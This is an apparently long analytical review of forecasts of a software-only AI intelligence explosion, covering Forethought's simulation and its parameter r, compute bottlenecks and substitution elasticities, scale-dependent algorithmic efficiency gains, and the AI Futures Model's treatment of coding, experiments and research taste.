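The first adjustment depends on how Forethought measures software. It counts one doubling as any improvement worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train a more capable system with twice the effective compute, and Forethought has to estimate how many doublings that extra capability is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so it uses 2. Counting only savings in the computation needed to run a system, Forethought gets an r of 1 to 2 before the downward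 adjustments.

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long the compute needed for image recognition takes to halve, 9 months from Epoch and 16 months from OpenAI. OpenAI's estimate, the AlexNet trend mentioned earlier, measures progress at a fixed level of performance, so Forethought treats the difference as progress that depended on growing hardware. But halving times for image recognition vary tenfold with the accuracy chosen, so the correction could easily be much larger or smaller.

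The reduction from 4 to 3 is also hard to square with Forethought's own equation, in which research input combines labour L with computation for experiments K:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(−beta) × (L^alpha × K^(1 − alpha))^lambda

Forethought's median values are alpha = 0.5, lambda = 0.6 and beta = 0.25. In its model, only labour grows once AI does the research, so r is alpha × lambda / beta, or 1.2. Progress accelerates if r exceeds 1.

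In Ho and Whitfill's example of an AI lab, labour grows 2.3-fold a year and computation 3.7-fold. If the two are weighted equally, crediting all progress to labour overstates r by a factor of 2.5. The 4 in the table should then fall to 1.6 instead of 3, and the later steps would bring it to about 0.6. Forethought argues that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that labs have not been able to run more of them because training runs grew along with the supply of chips. If so, growing computation explains less of past progress, and the smaller cut, to 3, is reasonable. The median r could therefore be above or below 1, depending on how large the most useful experiments are.

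### The simulation and its inputs

The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 OOMs | 11 OOMs |
| Effect of more labour on the pace (p = alpha × lambda) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

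Forethought collects estimates of the initial speed-up from surveys, AI 2027 and its own equation. Most lie between 10 and 28. Forethought chooses a lower median because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easier improvements.

Forethought estimates the ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning. It assumes that training the first such system takes about 10^28 FLOP, while a person's learning takes about 10^24, and allows 2 to 6 OOMs for this gap. It then lists ways learning could be more efficient than a person's. For example, a brain gets very little data for its size, and much of that data has nothing to do with AI research. Multiplying these guesses gives 4 to 14 OOMs, which Forethought cuts to 4 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. It calls this input a "massive remaining uncertainty". Even the low ends of the two ranges add up to 6 OOMs, which is above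 GATE's default of 4.

Each doubling of software changes the time that the next one takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

As in Davidson's earlier model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling.

Forethought assumes that software, measured in its own units, now doubles every three months and provides half of all AI progress. Eight doublings therefore equal one year of overall progress at the recent pace. Forethought also treats one OOM of effective compute as a year of progress, so a ceiling 11 OOMs away allows 88 doublings.

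#### Two runs

With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11 days. The table shows what happens next if r starts at 0.6 or 2.4 and the other inputs are at their medians.

| Software doublings | Equivalent overall progress | Time if r starts at 0.6 | Time if r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 1.9 months | 1.3 months |
| 12 | 1.5 years | 12 months | 2.5 months |
| 24 | 3 years | 12 years | 3.2 months |
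| 80 | 10 years | not within decades | 5.6 months |

When r starts at 0.6, the speed-up has almost worn off after a year, and a doubling takes 2.6 months. When r starts at 2.4, doubling times shorten to about five hours, then lengthen as progress nears the ceiling. The equation sets no minimum time for running experiments or training new systems. In a variant of the model, developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, which hardly changes the overall results. But training times can still shrink without limit in that variant, so it does not address the objection that some delay is unavoidable.

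### Results and sensitivity

Forethought draws all the inputs at random and finds a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress within some one-year period, and an 18% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same gains within four months are 41% and 12%. Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and warns against reading more precision into them. It also calculates roughly a 20% chance of a faster takeoff than the median in AI 2027.

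The next table changes one input at a time and gives the years of overall progress in the first year, calculated from Forethought's equations.

| Input changed | Low value | Median | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2, 8, 32) | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| r at the start (0.4, 1.2, 3.6) | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Distance to the ceiling (6, 11, 16 OOMs) | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| p (0.15, 0.3, 0.6) | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

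The probability of three years of progress in one year therefore depends mainly on the initial speed-up and r. A low value of either prevents this when the other inputs are at their medians. The initial speed-up has a large effect because it divides every later doubling time by the same factor.

The ceiling has a larger effect on the chance of making ten years of progress in one year. Forethought samples it uniformly between 6 and 16 years of progress, so 40% of the runs cannot reach ten years at all. The 18% result therefore means that about 30% of the remaining runs make ten years of progress in one year.

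Another variant lets AI speed up research gradually for five years before it takes over the research completely. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year, the most extreme outcome, nearly doubles to 32%. This variant starts further from the ceiling and with a higher r because it simulates the progress that the main version subtracts in advance. Forethought still considers its conclusion unchanged.

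### What if thinking cannot replace experiments?

Both reports leave room for a stronger objection. Researchers have to test their ideas, tests use chips, and better ideas may do little good without more tests. Davidson's takeoff model already limits substitution between research tasks, and the same kind of production function can describe labour and computation:

I = [alpha × L^rho + (1 − alpha) × K^rho]^(1/rho)

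When the elasticity of substitution is 1 (rho = 0), this function becomes the one Forethought uses, in which more labour always raises research input. When the elasticity is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research input, however much labour is added.

Suppose labour grows a thousandfold, computation stays fixed and the two have equal weights at the start. Research then speeds up by the following factors, leaving aside any penalty for parallel work:

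| Elasticity of substitution | rho | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 330 | no limit |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | no finite value | 1 | 1 |

Researchers at Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7, from a study of American factories, to argue that a software-only acceleration would end after less than one order of magnitude of improvement. Davidson could not reconstruct that exact figure, but a maximum speed-up of about sixfold leaves little room for an explosion.

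Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for runaway growth once AI can fully replace human researchers and computation is fixed:

- **Elasticity above 1:** lambda / beta must exceed 1, which is the usual condition.
- **Elasticity of exactly 1:** alpha × lambda / beta must exceed 1, so a smaller weight on labour raises the bar.
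- **Elasticity below 1:** beta must be negative, meaning that software gets easier to improve as it advances.

They consider the last condition implausible, because software progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. An elasticity of 0.95 would therefore rule out runaway growth, as would one of 0.5, though with 0.95 progress could go much further before slowing.

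### The evidence from AI companies

Until 2025, estimates of this elasticity came from other industries. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for AI research using data on hiring and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The two inputs are good substitutes if companies respond to a 1% change in relative prices by changing their ratio of compute to staff by more than 1%.

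The basic specification gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so extra thinking could easily replace computation. The other specification measures computation by the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. As models grow, each experiment needs more computation. This specification gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, a thousand times as many researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

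The same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the basic version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the result, but it does so completely. However, the experiment-based version depends more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's 2024 computing budget, which gave a third as much to research as to training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. Many of the wages also come from job postings and salary websites. The estimates therefore show that the important question is whether research needs computation or large experiments, but they do not answer it.

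### Davidson's replies

A few months earlier, Davidson (2025) had argued against a low elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He gives several reasons why estimates from factories are weak evidence about AI research. The factory studies mostly cover twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Finally, the elasticity tends to be higher over longer periods, when firms have time to reorganise around the input they have most of, and AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise a lab in days.

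Davidson's more direct argument, repeated from his takeoff report, is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the supposedly fixed input grows too. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck. His claim that the number fell also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that it stayed constant, and researchers could check which is right using the companies' own computing records.

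Davidson also thinks low elasticities imply implausibly low speed limits. At an elasticity of 0.7, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as it is today. He thinks such researchers could do much better by running smaller experiments, stopping failed ones early and removing waste at every stage. They would also need to find only one route to better AI that uses little computation. He concludes that rho is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that bottlenecks would probably not matter much until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude.

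That conclusion understates the effect on acceleration. Davidson compares the speed of research at each amount of labour, which differs only moderately at first. But whether research keeps accelerating depends on how much each further 1% of labour speeds it up. With rho at 0 and equal weights, the gain is 0.5% at any scale, so lambda / beta has to exceed 2. With rho at −0.2, the gain is only 0.2% after the 900-fold increase in labour at the start of Forethought's simulation, so lambda / beta has to be almost 5, about twice Forethought's median of 2.4. Research would still get a large initial boost, but it would then slow down unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

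In a comment on Davidson's essay, Ryan Greenblatt objected to the production function. The function treats labour and computation symmetrically, so a low elasticity also limits how much computation can help. A company with today's staff, but only one person with an abacus to do its computation, could use the function to conclude that modern chips would make its research only a few times faster. Since 2012, computation for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude and labour by three or four, so a single low elasticity is hard to reconcile with the whole period. In the discussion of an essay by Greenblatt and Mallen, Greenblatt instead uses an elasticity of 1, with a weight of 0.6 on labour, and puts the chance that a large software-only acceleration is feasible at roughly 50%.

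Davidson's own estimate is lower, at a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. The August simulation still uses an elasticity of 1, even though he had said that value was probably a bit too high. Its 57% and 18% figures therefore don't account for one of the main ways acceleration could fail.

Besides a shortage of compute for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers other shortages that could hold research back: human labour, data, and the compute needed to run AI researchers and train their successors.

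### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Forethought converts gains in capability into extra copies and adds them to r. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that capability and extra copies are not interchangeable. Under the usual growth law, enough first-year computer science students could outperform one of the best AI researchers, which seems wrong. In Tadepalli's model, AI must take over new research tasks fast enough and also become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. Both are needed because the tasks left to people slow down the rest, and a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks as AI takes them over.

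Each condition has its own r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is the continuous growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 (2.5-fold a year), divided by that of research staff, 0.86 (2.4-fold a year). The efficiency rate is based mainly on the falling computation needed to run models at a fixed level of performance. For capability, the central estimate of r is 3.45, based on the growth of METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths.

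Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, a figure that Tadepalli does not treat as a probability. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them. If this model is right, Forethought should not have doubled r to account for capability, because greater capability cannot make up for slow gains in efficiency. Uncertainty about the rate of those gains also matters more than everything else combined. Runaway growth occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest. Tadepalli leaves out computation for experiments, so the compute objection would apply in addition to both conditions.

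### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of the historical record will add little. They estimate r for language models at 1.9 when they measure research effort by counting papers, but including a lab's computation brings the estimate below 1. Neither measure captures ideas that spread between fields. For example, modern language models use a technique that came from image recognition, but a count of papers about language leaves out the work behind it. The growth law also may not hold for a sudden increase of several orders of magnitude in research labour, which is far outside the data.

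Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. A lab could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much each group improves its algorithms. This would directly test how well researchers' thinking can replace computation. Other experiments could check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or measure how much progress comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill admit that tests at the frontier would cost as much as frontier training runs, and they do not expect experiments to settle everything.

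Patel (2026) has since reported one such study in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. It compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in pre-training. Ho and Whitfill had suggested that a result like this could make software-only acceleration less likely. Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because the data improved mainly through machine-learning researchers finding better ways to filter it and generate it artificially, work that AI could take over. The study does not cover the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models or measure how much computation the researchers needed to find those methods.

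Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, still thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. In a discussion published on 27 November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gives a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He says his view of this feedback loop is the main difference between him and people who expect superintelligence soon.

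Erdil and Forethought disagree less than these positions suggest. Erdil loosely describes the scenario as ten years of progress in six months. Forethought's simulation gives a 12% chance of that much progress within four months and an 18% chance within a year, even assuming that AI has taken over all the research.

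## Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

The disputes over r mostly treat software efficiency as a single number, as do the models from Cotra's onwards. This assumes an improvement saves the same share of computation in a small training run as in the largest one. Davidson makes this assumption openly in the summary of his report published by Open Philanthropy, where software progress "merely decreases the compute required to train AGI". Epoch AI lists the same simplification among the limitations of *GATE*, whose single dimension of software progress "fails to capture how improvements may vary across different scales of computation".

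### One innovation on two scaling curves

Apart from the error that no model can avoid, a language model's prediction error falls with training computation along a power law:

reducible error = A × C^(−m)

C is training computation, and m is the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes. An innovation that lowers A without changing m saves the same share of computation at every scale. If it makes the curve steeper, the saving grows:

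saving = constant × C^d, where d = m_new / m_old − 1

C is now the computation used with the new method. Suppose an innovation saves half the computation at 10^18 FLOP and raises the slope from 0.060 to 0.070, so d is one sixth.

| Computation with the new method | Computation the old method needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2 × 10^18 FLOP | 2-fold |
| 10^21 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 6.3-fold |
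| 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 20-fold |

A lab that adopted this method at 10^18 FLOP and then only enlarged its training runs would seem to become ten times more efficient by 10^24 FLOP.

### Removing innovations from a small transformer

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether something like this happened to language models. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. The components included the activation function, the method of encoding word order, normalisation, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser (the rule for updating the network's parameters). Most of the changes affected the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

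The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. The researchers then multiplied this by published estimates for three things they had not tested: mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token (twofold), better data (threefold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold). The result is about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

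To test whether scale explained the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs ranging from 1.6 to 20.5 million.

| Design | Slope of the scaling curve |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The modern transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target error was lowered. The fitted curves imply an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets.

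The researchers treat the changes made to transformers since 2017 as independent of scale because the last two slopes are so close. That is reasonable over the range they tested. But if the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the saving from those changes would almost double over six orders of magnitude.

### Extending the curves to 2023

The other scale-dependent change concerns how labs divide computation between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional computation into larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow together, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla. According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts the computation needed by a factor of about 1.2 for a run of 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. These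 estimates assume that labs had followed the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended all their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of computation | 3.7-fold | 16% |
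| Later components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes whose value grows with scale therefore provide 88% of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in the slopes could explain the difference. Spread over 2017 to 2023, the gains in the third row would double efficiency only about every four years.

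The measured rate of progress also depends on which baseline model a forecaster uses. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute, efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger. But the same models stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate measured against that baseline is zero.

### Can such small experiments support the conclusion?

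The final experiments took three days on eight older-model graphics chips. Epoch AI objects that extending the curves by five orders of magnitude is a very bold extrapolation, and that the amount of scale dependence may itself change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity test supports the first point. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer slopes by up to 25% in either direction shifts the total gain from 3,360-fold to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured error at 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress throughout that range.

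Older data give a very different figure. The slopes in these experiments imply that the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of roughly 45,000 between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP, whereas the reviewer of Davidson's takeoff model estimated 150. The evidence that the transformer scales better is fairly good, but it leaves the size of the difference very uncertain.

Another weakness is that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time tuning large LSTMs. A well-tuned LSTM might therefore do better than the fitted curve predicts, which would reduce both the total gain and its dependence on scale.

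In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a commenter objects that Gundlach and colleagues did not test more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models, including an optimiser that may be worth a factor of two by itself. One of the researchers replied that they were trying to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate, which ends in 2023. That answers the objection for progress up to 2023, but it leaves open whether more recent progress depends on scale.

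Efficiency gains may well depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10^20, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to work better at scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured this effect cleanly.

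Ho and colleagues' data do not separate the effect of scale from progress over time well, because training runs grew steadily over the period. Their method could in principle separate the two, since the data contain models of many sizes and dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same computation, the fit should show no progress. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the study, now thinks scale dependence and better data both played an important part in the progress it measured.

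### Better data and one-off optimisations

Ho considers it implausible that new algorithms alone explain the fastest estimates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. Their designs do not seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Scale dependence could explain part of the gap, but Ho notes that capabilities also improved in the year before he wrote, when training computation grew little. Better data seems more likely to explain that improvement.

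*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the apparent exponential combines several kinds of progress, only some of which can continue at the same pace. The essay attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, to better learning algorithms other than the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Much of the other work adapts software to particular chips, which can save a lot of money but has a limit, because a lab cannot use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. A commenter's figures suggest that large training runs have used about 38% to 55% of capacity since 2022, compared with 30% on a single chip in 2019. Engineers work hard to keep utilisation from falling as clusters grow, but counting that work as software progress, on top of the growth in computation, would count the same gain twice.

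The essay checks this account against nanochat, an open project that reproduces GPT-2's performance. Training costs fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, a factor of 600 in seven years. One possible breakdown is:

| Source | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
| Optimisation for particular chips | 2.5-fold |
| Better data | 8-fold |

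Without the hardware, the gain is 100-fold, which means the cost halves about every 13 months. With the learning algorithms alone, the cost would halve only every three years. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides better evidence on the role of data. Patel cited its experiment in his reply to objections about recursive self-improvement. Patel and Han combined model designs and public training datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12-fold saving and newer designs a 3.7-fold saving.

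Using the newest data and the newest design together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the combined gain is only about a third of the product, so multiplying the gains from individual innovations can greatly exaggerate progress.

Patel and Han warn that the balance between data gains and design gains could differ in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from careful filtering, while a large one can learn from lower-quality text and needs much more text overall. Many changes to model design also matter mainly because they keep large training runs stable. Data gains may therefore shrink with scale while design gains grow, so a result at 10^19 FLOP is weak evidence of which matters more at the frontier.

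Part of the gain from data may also be specific to the tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) compares Qwen3, trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, with the older Llama 2, trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures that. The measured efficiency gain partly reflects a change in what models learn, though this matters little if benchmarks cover the abilities forecasters care about.

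### What happens to r when computation stops growing

If the value of existing methods grows with training runs, measured software progress has two parts:

growth rate of S = growth from new ideas + d × growth rate of training computation

Here d is the exponent in the formula for the saving. Suppose S triples every year, a continuous growth rate of 110%, while training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use. Their 63% yearly gain from scale alone is a continuous growth rate of 49%, which leaves 61 percentage points from new ideas.

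| Growth of training computation | Growth of S without scale dependence | Growth of S with scale dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| 2-fold a year (half the continuous rate) | 3-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year |
| None | 3-fold a year | 1.8-fold a year |

If computation stopped growing for ten years, S would rise about 59,000-fold without scale dependence but only about 450-fold with it. Scale dependence would slow software progress even if researchers found new ideas as quickly as before. This slowdown adds to the one in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, where less computation means fewer experiments.

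Forethought reaches a similar result from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which extended the curves to 2025. As training runs grew, efficiency doubled about every seven months from 2017. Had training runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the transformer.

In Ho and Whitfill's example of an AI lab, r was 1.3 with labour as the only input. Counting only the progress that comes from new ideas lowers it to 61 / 85, or about 0.7, which is below the threshold for acceleration. To the extent that past trends depended on growing training runs, estimates of r based on those trends are too high if computation is fixed.

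The correction for scale matters less if software progress is faster. With a tenfold gain each year, r falls from 2.7 to 2.1, provided that scale still contributes 49 percentage points. The higher rate and the deduction for scale have opposite effects, and Ho thinks the net effect is unclear, but he now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before. He still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

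Ho also writes that, to his knowledge, existing models do not explicitly treat larger training runs as a source of software progress. But Forethought's August 2025 simulation comes close, because it already multiplies r by 9/16 to account for the lack of larger hardware. This is almost the same reduction as from 110 to 61, so applying both would probably count the same effect twice.

### If small-scale gains carry over

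If improvements found in small runs save just as much computation in large ones, software progress would continue even after training runs stopped growing, and estimates of past progress would not need to be lowered to account for growing scale. AI researchers could also test thousands of ideas with little computation and apply the best ones to the largest models. This would weaken the argument that a shortage of computation for experiments prevents acceleration.

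Improvements to data may be the best candidates for this. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find many of them just by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. But this works only if the datasets rank the same at larger scales. Forethought cites a study in which data filtering helps small training runs but hurts large ones. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

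Scale dependence could also make future discoveries more valuable. The innovation in the first example, which improves efficiency 2-fold at 10^18 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^24, would improve it 200-fold at 10^30. If AI takes over research when training runs are that large, a single innovation that steepens the scaling curve would immediately bring a gain that no lab could have obtained at today's scale. Larger runs may also make such innovations easier to notice. Forethought therefore thinks that accepting scale dependence could either lower or raise a forecast of progress with fixed computation. The lower forecast has more direct support because it relies on measured curves, while the higher one depends on undiscovered methods.

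Scale dependence can bring the date forward in forecasts that start from a training requirement. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A forecaster who measured the example innovation at 10^24 FLOP would divide that requirement by 20. If the innovation's scaling curve stayed straight, it would reduce the requirement about 400-fold, to 7 × 10^31 FLOP. At the pace Cotra first assumed for affordable computation, the forecast date would then be almost five years earlier than the date obtained by dividing by 20.

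Such a long extrapolation may fail for physical reasons. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs at some point between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. Beyond that point, an algorithm that needs less communication could be more useful than one with a steeper scaling curve, but a measure of efficiency that counts only FLOP would not capture this advantage.

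## The AI Futures Model in December 2025, with coding, experiments and research taste

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its two AI 2027 forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which covers timelines and takeoff. The model treats coding, experiments and research taste separately, and it calculates software efficiency from a growth law. Like most earlier models, it assumes that a software improvement saves the same share of computation at every scale. In most of its simulations, software provides more than half of the progress towards AGI.

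### From coding to effective compute

According to a summary in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the model's equations start with coding. The model divides human and AI coders among many kinds of coding task. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of these tasks and becomes more efficient at those it can already do. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of one third, so the tasks left to people limit total coding output.

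Total coding labour is L, but coding speed is only L^0.5 because parallel work is partly wasted. Coding speed and the computation available for experiments, K, together determine X, the rate at which the lab runs experiments:

X = [a × (K^0.65)^rho + (1 − a) × (L^0.5)^rho]^(1/rho)

The median rho is −0.155, which means an elasticity of substitution of 0.87 between coding and computation. That elasticity is within the range Davidson considers likely and is low enough for a fixed stock of chips to limit the number of experiments.

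Research taste, T, sets the value of each experiment. Multiplying T by X gives research effort, which drives software efficiency through the usual growth law:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(−beta) × T × X

A higher S raises effective compute, which in turn improves both AI's coding and its taste.

| Median parameter | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on coding labour | 0.5 | 100 times the labour makes coding 10 times as fast |
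| Exponent on experiment computation | 0.65 | 10 times the chips count as 4.5 times |
| Taste of the best researcher relative to the median | 3.7 | The best is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median |
| Taste exponent (tau) | 0.248 | Taste doubles when effective compute grows 16-fold |
| Difficulty exponent (beta) | 0.315 | Doubling cumulative research effort doubles S 3.2 times |

The 3.2 doublings are not comparable with Davidson's 1.25, because the AI Futures Model counts research effort after deducting the penalties for parallel coding and scarce chips, so effort grows more slowly than staff or spending. Even so, AI Futures Project calls its estimate of beta fairly aggressive.

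The next table shows why automating code has a limited effect. It assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks and a fixed stock of chips. It also assumes that infinitely fast coding would make research 20 times as fast, which is the geometric midpoint of the modellers' 90% interval, 2 to 201.

| Coding tasks automated | Increase in coding speed | Increase in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
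| 90% | 5.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 99% | 32-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 100% | no limit | 20-fold |

Most further acceleration has to come from research taste. If AI with the taste of the best human researcher replaced everyone at a lab, the same number of experiments would produce about 3.4 times as much progress.

AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameters have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses. The trend in time horizons comes from METR's measurements. The taste exponent comes from data on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures, but applying those data to taste is a judgement. The parameters for experiments come from estimates of how human researchers would do with much more computation or unlimited coding labour, conditions nobody has observed.

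### How the time horizon sets the date for automated coding

An automated coder (AC) is an AI system that can use 5% of a project's computation to replace its whole coding staff. It does not have to be as fast or as cheap to run as the superhuman coder in AI 2027.

To estimate how much effective compute an AC needs, the modellers simulate past progress without AI help, which lets them convert METR's horizon trend over time into a trend over effective compute. They extend that trend to the horizon they think an AC needs, and take the effective compute there as the level at which AI can do every coding task.

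The required horizon is a guess. Kokotajlo chose three years and Lifland about 125 years, both at 80% reliability. These differ by 5.4 doublings, which would take about two and a half years at 5.5 months per doubling. A commenter thought even three years was far more than AI would need before experiments and research taste became the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was excessive. Another commenter defended long requirements as a way to allow for tacit knowledge.

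The modellers also assume that each doubling of the horizon takes less additional effective compute than the last. If each doubling takes the same amount instead, Kokotajlo's AC date moves five years later, to 2034, or only to 2030 if the horizon keeps doubling every four months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one parameter can move the AC date from 2028 to 2049, and argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine its value.

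### The taste-only condition

Suppose AI does all the research, while the stock of chips and the rate of experiments stay fixed. Only taste can then speed up research. Taste is proportional to S^tau, so the growth law becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(tau − beta)

Progress accelerates if tau is greater than beta, which AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. The condition resembles the one for software-only acceleration, with tau in place of lambda. Doubling taste requires 1/tau doublings of S, so each doubling of taste takes b times as long as the one before:

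b = 2^(beta / tau − 1)

With the median parameters, b is 2^(0.315 / 0.248 − 1), or 1.2. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone does not produce acceleration. But the parameters are very uncertain. Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027, where b was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, a 16-fold gain takes 32 months when b is 1.2 and 15 months when b is 0.7.

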